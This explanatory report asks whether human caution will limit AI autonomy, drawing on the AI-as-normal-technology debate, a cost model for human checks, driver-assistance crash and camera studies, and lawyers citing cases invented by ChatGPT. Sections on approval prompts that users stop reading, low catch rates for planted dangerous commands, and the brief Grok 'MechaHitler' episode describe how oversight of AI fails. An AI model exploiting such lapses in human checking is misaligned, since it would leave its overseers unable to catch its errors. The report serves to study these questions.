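# Over-delegation to AI as evidence that human caution will not limit its autonomy

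## What does it mean to say that human caution limits AI autonomy?

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it works without a person directing it or checking what it does. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has little autonomy. A coding agent that writes software and runs commands by itself for minutes or hours can have a lot, and so can a self-driving car. How much autonomy such systems get depends partly on what they can do and partly on what people allow.

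Some scholars expect people to give AI rather little autonomy. They reason that handing a task to a machine that sometimes fails is risky, so drivers, doctors, firms and governments will keep control of anything important, perhaps long after machines can do it. This report calls this supposed limit the willingness brake. It comes from people's reluctance to delegate rather than from what AI systems can do.

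Many people have shown no reluctance to rely on AI. Drivers have stopped watching the road in cars that needed their supervision. Lawyers have filed court papers citing decisions that a chatbot invented, and software developers have turned off all permission requests for agents that can delete their files. If people do this with systems they could easily learn are fallible, human caution looks like a weak limit on AI autonomy. Whether it is weak depends on what caution is supposed to do and who is supposed to exercise it.

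### Who expects caution to hold AI back

The main statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades even if the technology improves quickly, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly.

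Caution comes into this account in two places, one of which is a claim about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor see "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already at work wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these still use simple statistical models of decades-old design, with a few hand-picked inputs. They argue that safety is a major reason, since complex models fail in ways that testing misses. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which is known only after treatment has begun.

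The other claim is about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies will always be tempted to let AI carry out bigger tasks from end to end, but that doing so makes the work harder to follow and control, and the resulting risks will be "a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect the market to provide most of this check, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. Regulation should cover what the market misses. As of early 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, though that could change.

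Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says more plainly that doctors may be using more AI but are not about to start "YOLOing it" (slang for acting with no thought of the consequences) and leave their decisions to ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They attribute this restraint partly to doctors knowing the difference between getting a second opinion and handing over the decision, and at least as much to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices.

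In their version, then, individuals' own caution is only part of what limits AI autonomy. Much of the limit comes from gatekeepers, such as employers, courts, insurers and regulators, that can allow or forbid delegation by others. Carelessness by a medical board would therefore seriously weaken their version in a way that one doctor's carelessness would not.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt, as their critics often do, that having a person approve every action can work in most settings. It loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They put their hopes instead in audits, monitoring that calls in a human only when something looks wrong, access limited to what the task requires, and automatic cut-outs. Evidence that users click "yes" without reading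 is therefore close to what they predicted. Unless the other methods are also missing, it doesn't count against the claim that human caution limits AI autonomy.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) broadened the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to go on improving fast, but hold that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. Caution is only one of the things that can slow this change. A hospital might leave an AI system unused because the hospital's records are disorganised or because nobody has had time to redesign the ward's routine. One rough test is to imagine that everyone stopped worrying about AI's mistakes overnight. Any delay that remained would have nothing to do with the willingness brake. AI could therefore spread slowly even if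 the brake were weak, and evidence about reckless drivers cannot settle how fast it will spread. Kapoor and colleagues also think some reluctance is unwise, and list resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, among the ways in which protecting the status quo impedes progress.

The best-known opponents of this position are the AI Futures Project, the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* summarises the position as the belief that people will be so concerned about safety that they may take decades to be willing to use AI. This summary is narrower and more psychological than the original argument, which relies on regulators and on the poor business case for unreliable products. Their main objection still applies to the original, however. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most conservative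 adopters, such as hospitals that buy a sepsis predictor after months of meetings, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and they mention the lawyers who cited nonexistent cases.

Evidence of over-delegation is more useful here than evidence of fast adoption, because people can adopt AI quickly while giving it hardly any autonomy. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing still makes the decision, and has arguably added a check on it. A lawyer who files whatever the chatbot wrote has delegated the content of the filing to it.

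### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Arguments about whether human caution limits AI autonomy easily go wrong because "what AI can do" can refer to either capability or reliability. Capability is what a system can do when it succeeds, and reliability is how rarely it fails at a task under the conditions in which people use it. An agent that books the right flight 19 times out of 20 is capable of booking flights, but few travellers would trust it with their credit card. Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference the "capability-reliability gap", and in 2025 they considered it a major barrier to useful agents. Their main example is self-driving cars. Each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, so a process that took hours for a game-playing program took more than two decades for cars.

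*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay the Knight Institute published in 2025, treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. The essay ranks agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

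Ranking systems by their design measures granted autonomy, which is what a user formally lets a system do without asking first. It can miss effective autonomy, which is what the system actually does unchecked. Many agents show an approval prompt to ask the user's permission before they take an action. A user who approves these prompts without reading them is formally an approver but has in practice become an observer. The product's settings stay the same, so they would not reveal that the user has stopped checking the agent's actions.

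The same problem is more dangerous in cars. The engineering society SAE International rates driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Safety depends partly on the driver watching. When the driver looks down at a phone, the granted autonomy is still Level 2, but the car is driving unsupervised, which it was never reliable enough to do.

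In a 1997 paper on humans and automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. A pilot who stops monitoring the autopilot is misusing it. An operator who switches off an alarm after too many false warnings, and so misses a real one, is an example of disuse. The distinction lets us judge reliance by whether it fits the machine, instead of treating trust as good or bad in itself. The terms are less useful today because most writers on AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor, use "misuse" for deliberate harm such as fraud. "Over-delegation" and "under-delegation" avoid this confusion and can be defined exactly.

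### When dropping a check is a mistake

Suppose a person checks a system's work before it takes effect. Each check imposes a burden s, which includes the person's time and any delay to the work. The system fails with probability q, and the check catches a failure with probability d. An uncaught failure causes an average loss of L.

Without the check, the expected loss per task is q × L. With the check, failures still slip through at the rate q × (1 − d), so the expected loss is q × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost s of checking. Subtract one from the other and the check turns out to save q × d × L and to cost s. Dropping it is over-delegation when

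q × d × L > s

and keeping it is under-delegation when the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose an agent updates a firm's customer database, and a developer reads each change before it goes through. Reading a change costs $5 of the developer's time. The agent makes a serious mistake in 1 change out of 1,000, the developer spots 80% of serious mistakes, and a mistake that gets through costs $20,000. The check therefore averts an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $16 per change. That is well above its $5 cost, so skipping it makes the world $11 poorer per change, on average.

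The developer, however, decides based on the failure rate they believe in and the part of the loss they will personally suffer, rather than these numbers. If only a quarter of the $20,000 falls on the developer, in lost bonus or a ruined weekend, and the rest falls on the employer and its customers, the check saves the developer an expected $4 but takes effort worth $5 to them, so they drop it. In this example, anyone who bears less than about 31% of the loss has a private reason to stop checking.

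The developer might also bear the whole loss but believe that the agent fails only once in 5,000 changes. The check then seems to avert just $3.20 in expected losses, so the developer again drops it. That belief could be reasonable. With a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a user has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 changes without seeing a serious mistake. The size of the loss is just as easy to misjudge. If 99 failures in 100 cost $100 and the hundredth costs about $2 million, the average is still roughly $20,000, yet most people who have experienced a failure will remember a $100 loss.

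These two causes of the same mistake need different remedies. Better information would help the developer who has the failure rate wrong, but not the one who passes three quarters of the damage on to others, because that developer has made no factual error.

Whether the check is worth having also depends on the catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If a tired developer catches serious mistakes at that rate, the check saves $2.72 and costs $5, so it is no longer worth having. In this example, the same is true of any catch rate below 25%. A developer who turns off the prompts because nobody was reading them properly may therefore be right to do so.

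A careless check usually costs less than a careful one. If skimming costs $1 instead of $5, it is still worth doing, because it averts $2.72 in losses. But the developer now nets $1.72 from each check instead of $11. The developer began over-delegating when they went from reading to skimming, possibly months before anyone changed a setting.

All this makes over-delegation harder to prove than news coverage implies. Someone who removed a check may have been right to do so, even if a disaster followed, because the check may have been useless or too expensive. If reading each change cost $20, dropping the check would be correct even though one change in a thousand would go badly wrong. Such failures reach the news, while the thousands of similar delegations that saved time and hurt nobody do not. The lawyers are still a fairly clear case, since looking up a citation takes minutes and a sanction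 can harm a lawyer's career for years. With coding agents, much more depends on what the agent can access.

### The argument against the brake

Inferring from careless drivers and lawyers that caution will not limit AI's autonomy requires something like the following five premises.

1. Users grant AI systems more autonomy than the systems' reliability warrants.
2. They do this commonly.
3. The causes will last.
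4. Failures do not make them stop.
5. The choices of these users are the ones that set how much autonomy AI gets.

Vivid cases support the opening premise but are weak evidence that such behaviour is common. A thousand invented citations might come from one lawyer in ten or from one in a thousand, and we would have to count the careful lawyers to know which. Some causes may be temporary, since a company can quickly change a misleading product name or a bad default setting. But people's attention may simply fade whenever a machine usually works, a tendency that researchers call automation complacency, and that would be much harder to change. A more reliable system might then get less supervision than its remaining failures require.

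The two camps disagree about how people will respond to AI failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to lead people to grant AI less autonomy or add a check. They point out that Uber sold its self-driving unit and that Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. The AI Futures Project cites a case that went the other way. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. The Grok case is weak evidence about delegation, because a wrong answer on a social network does almost no harm to the person who asked. It also differs from the car cases in that the car companies had a regulator who could take their licence away.

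The two sides disagree most about the claim that these users set the level of autonomy. If most individuals over-delegate but hospitals, courts and insurers forbid the delegations that matter most, human caution still limits AI autonomy, because institutions contain individual recklessness. The AI Futures Project replies that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than all other groups. It describes the companies as lightly regulated and quick to use their own latest models. The two sides barely engage with each other on armed forces, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They also accept that some future uses of AI will resemble social media more than transport. People can usually tell whose product failed when a car crashes, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms have done to society, and regulators were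 slow to act on them. When nobody can trace the harm, the market and regulators have little to react to.

Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would not follow from them alone. Over-delegation compares what a user hands over with how reliable the system is at that task. The willingness brake compares the autonomy AI gets with everything AI is capable of. The second standard is far higher, because systems can do many things that they cannot yet do dependably. In another hypothetical example, an agent can do 100 different jobs in a company on a good day, but is reliable enough to do only 10 of them unchecked. If the manager lets it do 15 unchecked, the manager has over-delegated five jobs, and someone may well get hurt, but people still check the other 85. A critic of the brake could correctly cite this company as evidence of recklessness, even though it is also evidence of the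 restraint that a defender describes.

The real cases follow the same pattern. The driver with the phone was still behind the wheel and had chosen where to go. The lawyer with the invented precedents had still taken on the client, picked the argument and signed the filing. Each gave up one important check on a system that did a small part of the job.

AI companies say that much of their models' capability goes unused. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Among its own staff, success on the hardest coding tasks had doubled between August and December while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief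 executive, Satya Nadella, make similar claims. All three would profit if customers delegated more, so their claims deserve some suspicion. If they are even roughly right, over-delegation coexists with a large amount of unused capability.

Unused capability would not prove that human caution limits AI autonomy, either. People may leave capability unused because they are wary, because they have not thought of a use for it, or because their software does not connect to it, and only wariness counts as caution. The gap between what an AI can do and what people delegate to it may also close. If the imaginary agent becomes reliable enough to do 80 of its 100 jobs unchecked, and the manager still delegates 50% more jobs than it can reliably do, the manager will delegate all 100.

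## What do drivers do with cars that still need watching?

Driver-assistance systems have produced a long record of how ordinary people treat a machine they are supposed to supervise. By the end of 2023, Tesla had equipped about two million American cars with its Autopilot system. Researchers have filmed volunteers using such systems for weeks at a time. Federal investigators have recovered data from crashed cars showing where the driver was looking, sometimes with a precision of a fifth of a second.

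### What the systems require

Five Level 2 systems come up repeatedly in the research and crash reports: Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD; General Motors' Super Cruise; Ford's BlueCruise; and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All five combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other cars, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. FSD also drives on city streets and parks the car.

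The cars check attention in two ways. A steering torque sensor detects the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel. This is evidence that somebody is holding the wheel, but it reveals little about where they are looking. A cabin camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, which comes closer to measuring attention, although a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

| System | Hands | Attention check |
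|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | On the wheel | Steering torque, plus a cabin camera since 2021 |
| FSD (Supervised) | Early versions needed regular steering input | Now a cabin camera |
| Super Cruise | May stay off for long periods | Cabin camera |
| BlueCruise, hands-free mode | May stay off on approved highways | Cabin camera |
| BlueCruise, hands-required mode | On the wheel | Steering torque and cabin camera |
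| ProPILOT Assist | On the wheel | Steering wheel sensors |

The systems also differ in how they respond when a driver ignores the warnings. Autopilot and Super Cruise eventually locked the driver out of the feature, while ProPILOT had no lockout, according to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. BlueCruise gives a series of alerts and then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

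### The Autopilot crashes

In June 2022 the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an engineering analysis, EA22002, to find out whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

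That left 467 crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least hit less hard. In another 111, the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on wet surfaces.

The 211 frontal collisions are the clearest evidence of over-delegation, because NHTSA judged that a driver who was watching the road, and so checking the system, would have had time to respond. These collisions make up 45% of the crashes NHTSA kept in its analysis, but only 22% of those it first reviewed.

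The other crashes are harder to interpret. Autopilot's lane keeping turns off when the driver steers, whereas ProPILOT's stays on. A driver who nudged the wheel too hard to satisfy the torque sensor could turn off lane keeping without realising it. Somebody watching the lane would probably notice soon, but confusing controls are at least part of the problem. The drivers who crashed on wet roads were using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla advised against. They may have been watching the whole time, and some might have slid off the road even without Autopilot.

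NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. It put much of the blame on Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and took over much of the control, which gave drivers confidence, but its attention checks were too weak to ensure they kept watching. After comparing Autopilot with other makers' systems, NHTSA called this combination a mismatch that left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected from the system and what it could do. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

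Crash records don't show how many drivers looked away and got home safely, and we can't tell from NHTSA's summary whether the same people would have crashed less often without Autopilot. The evidence on ordinary driving comes from surveys and in-car cameras.

### What owners say

In its 2022 survey, IIHS questioned about 600 owners who regularly used Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT, roughly 200 for each system. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. All three groups said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. Around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off during a drive and would not restart. Some had probably mistaken a brief suspension for a lockout, but IIHS thought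 many must have ignored warnings or repeatedly broken the rules.

These answers are several years old. The self-driving figures also describe only an attitude, and someone who is comfortable treating a car as self-driving may still watch it most of the time. The gap between ProPILOT and the other two systems is too large to be chance in groups of 200, but differences between the cars may not explain all of it. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, the journal version of the survey, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) warn that the owners also differ. For instance, most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

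Other drivers said in a questionnaire for *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* that they monitored the car most of the time, and that texting, sleeping and watching videos were among the things they did least. By contrast, *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, based on interviews with 103 people in Tesla's test programme, describes drivers who grew complacent over time. Some hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the torque sensor, and some fell asleep. The risk was high on simple highways. People have reasons to play down dangerous behaviour, so admissions of it are probably more informative than claims to be careful, but we cannot estimate from interviews with test volunteers how common it is.

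*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found in survey data that Americans' preferences shifted towards Level 2 automation, which keeps a human in charge, whatever level they had chosen at first. Comfort with fully automated private cars and robotaxis fell, and malfunction was the most common worry at every level of automation. This looks like the caution that is supposed to limit AI's autonomy, but preferring to stay in charge does little to limit it if drivers then stop watching.

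### What the cameras recorded

The best evidence on whether drivers supervise partly automated cars comes from field studies by IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers lent volunteers cars with cameras for a month and told them to drive as usual.

An early study followed ten people driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. After a month with the system, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) gives these corrected figures, which IIHS produced by having all the Volvo footage recoded after it found errors in the original coding.

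In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues applied the same method to 29 drivers in three groups. Analysts recorded every time a driver handled a phone, ate, groomed or fiddled with the controls for at least half a second, counting only driving above 25 mph on highways with entry and exit ramps. All three groups did these things more with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two groups also did them more in the second two weeks than in the first, as one would expect if familiarity breeds automation complacency.

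The third group was distracted from the beginning. Its members were doing something else for over 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they adapted faster because they did a lot of highway driving, where the system works best. But instructors had told them mainly about the system's benefits, and the first two groups mainly about its limits. The third group also had newer software, so the study can't separate these explanations.

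Phones seem to account for most of the difference. Over all their highway driving, with and without automation, the third group spent 14.4% of the time handling a phone or the car's controls, compared with about 5.5% in each of the other groups. All three groups ate and groomed about equally often. The third group had only nine members, so one or two heavy phone users might have raised its average considerably.

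The companion study of Autopilot shows the problem with monitoring drivers only by steering torque. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on that measure alone at the time. They drove a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. During about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

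Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel, rather than to pay attention. Video showed that around the warnings they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before, and that they let go of the wheel sooner after a warning stopped. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers who are trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do just that.

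A study of Super Cruise gives a more favourable picture. The MIT researcher Pnina Gershon had expected drivers to turn the system on when it became available and leave it on until their exit. Instead, they took back control far more often than she had anticipated, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021).

Both findings can be true, since drivers may take over when traffic gets complicated and pick up their phones when the road is empty. This could even be a sensible way to divide attention, because a failure is less likely on an easy road and watching for it is tedious. It becomes dangerous when an easy road contains something the system cannot handle. At highway speed, even a very rare failure can kill, so the expected harm may still outweigh the effort of watching.

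### Looking away without an alarm

In each of two crashes in 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car on a highway at night, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

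BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the clock. In principle, a driver could spend the whole trip looking away for 4.9 seconds at a time and glancing back for 0.2 seconds, which would mean watching the road about 4% of the time without ever hearing an alert.

The driver in San Antonio, Texas, came close to doing this. He was travelling at about 75 mph and following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash he looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car covered roughly 550 feet in that time, and he watched the road for one second of it. The monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had warned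 him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Two weeks later, according to Ford's notes, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". If he believed it, other drivers may be just as mistaken when they fill in questionnaires.

He hit a stopped Honda and killed its driver, who was very drunk and may have stopped in the lane for that reason. Moments earlier, a woman driving without cruise control had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda.

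The Ford driver probably did not know how much depended on him. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise cause sudden braking. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to react reliably to a stationary car at night and at high speed. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but did not mention the 65 mph cutoff. A driver whose car had always slowed smoothly behind moving traffic would have had little reason to suspect that there was one.

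The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. It is weaker evidence about trust in automation because the driver might well have crashed an ordinary car. She had been drinking, may also have felt the effects of cannabis, and was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. But the crash does expose another flaw in the driver monitoring. The system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, likely a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When the investigators had another driver in the same model look at a phone held in that position, the system consistently recorded him as looking at the road.

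The NTSB named overreliance on BlueCruise in the probable cause of both crashes. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. Ford's statement is compatible with the findings, because the NTSB mainly criticized how Ford had designed the system to work.

Stricter monitoring already exists. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, a system must detect drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver exceeded that limit. Another alert might not have saved the man in the Honda, because the San Antonio driver had already received two and gone back to the screen.

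### What "engaged" leaves out

Newer software does more of the driving, and some owners let it do nearly all. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* describes a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimated his own use at about 95%. This is heavy use of a Level 2 system, but it isn't over-delegation if he watches the road throughout.

Other drivers openly stop watching the road. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, collected clips that owners had posted of themselves asleep, playing video games, watching live television or typing on a laptop while the car drove. One boasted that he had got around the camera that tracks his eyes. The clips show that drivers can get around this check and that some are proud of it, but not how common this is.

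Fatal crashes continued through 2026. July had a record 236 reported crashes with Tesla's driver assistance, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two cases in which a Tesla stood still in a live traffic lane with the system engaged. In October, Lambert (2026) reported on a crash that killed a man, in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

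These deaths are not clear evidence of over-delegation, because "engaged" means that the system was on, not that the driver had stopped watching. If a Tesla stops suddenly in a traffic lane, even an alert driver may not have time to react. Tesla redacted the reasons for those two stops. Newsday reported in March 2026 that NHTSA was also investigating nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions in which FSD's cameras missed hazards and the software did not quickly alert the driver. Some of those drivers may have relied on the car to tell them when to take over, which drivers are not supposed to do with a Level 2 system. Others may not have been able to see the hazard either.

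Even a record monthly crash count is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles people drove with the system on. In EA22002, NHTSA discarded about half of the reported crashes after examining them closely. Other crashes never reach the regulator. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called.

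A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how misleading the word "engaged" can be. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that he also told them he had passed out while using it. His account made the crash sound like a clear case of trusting the software too much.

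In July, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD but, according to the car's data, had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down on a street with a 30 mph limit. The Next Web reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which could include a medical emergency. If he pressed the pedal deliberately, he was taking control away from the software, and the woman in the house might have been spared if the car had not responded to the accelerator.

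## Why do lawyers file citations that do not exist?

Hallucinated citations, which are references to decisions or quotations that an AI system invented, reach a court when nobody looks them up. They are the clearest example of people skipping a quick check on an AI system, because looking up a court decision takes a few minutes and a lawyer needs to do it only once per citation. Watching the road while a car drives itself, by contrast, is tedious and lasts the whole drive.

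American lawyers argue largely by citing earlier decisions. A typical citation gives the names of the parties, then the volume, series of law reports and page, so "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Anyone can check whether the case exists by looking there.

### How a language model invents a case

A language model first learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. Citations follow a strict format, so the model easily learns to write ones that look right. But no pattern connects a particular case to, say, volume 925, page 1339. The model would have to memorise that fact, which may have appeared in its training text once or never.

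*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model trained this way will get some arbitrary facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage. An obscure appeal decision is a similar kind of fact.

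Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. The tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. The share of fake citations fell from about 25% in the earliest models to a low of 1.23% in a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only cases that did not exist or whose name did not match the citation, so they leave out real cases that the model misdescribed. The newest model tested is about a year old, and current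 ones may do better.

Even a low rate of fake citations adds up over a whole brief. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the 1.23% rate, and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate.

### What the check costs

The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free website where anyone can enter a citation and see the case it points to. Its software for developers can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million known ones (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

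Suppose a lookup takes three minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $15. With a failure rate of 1.23%, and assuming a lookup always exposes a fake, the lookup is worth doing if a fake citation does more than about $1,200 of damage on average. At 6.57%, the threshold is about $230. Slightly more than four hours of the opposing lawyer's time would exceed even the higher threshold, before counting the judge's time or any harm to the client.

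Liu and colleagues point out that checking a citation can take much longer when the case does not exist. A judge or opponent who wants to prove that a case is fake may have to search several databases. The lawyer writing the brief has an easier job, because they can leave out any case they can't find.

The calculation is less clear for subtler errors. A lookup will not show that a real case fails to support the argument, or that a later court overturned it. Hicks recommends reading the case carefully to catch the first error and using a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, to catch the second. Both take longer than a lookup, but lawyers were already expected to do both before they had AI.

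### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In his June 2023 sanctions ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel described what Mata's lawyers did next.

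Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, had about 30 years of experience but had always practised in state courts. His firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for filing the claim, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

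One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a passenger who lost his seat because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz knew of free websites for looking up cases, and he searched for *Varghese* but could not find it. He told the court he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. He had confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases, which may have reassured him.

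Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The judge then ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz compiled excerpts from ChatGPT, and LoDuca filed them with an affidavit that Schwartz had written for him. The two men did not begin to admit what had happened until late May, almost three months after the original filing.

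Castel fined them for bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. His findings make it hard to attribute the whole affair to ignorance of a new technology. Schwartz may well not have known that ChatGPT could invent a case, but he needed no technical knowledge to see a problem with citing a decision he had searched for and failed to find. Castel could not tell whether Schwartz searched before the original filing or only before he later submitted the excerpts, but in either case Schwartz gave the court material he had reason to doubt without saying so.

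### Other routes to the same mistake

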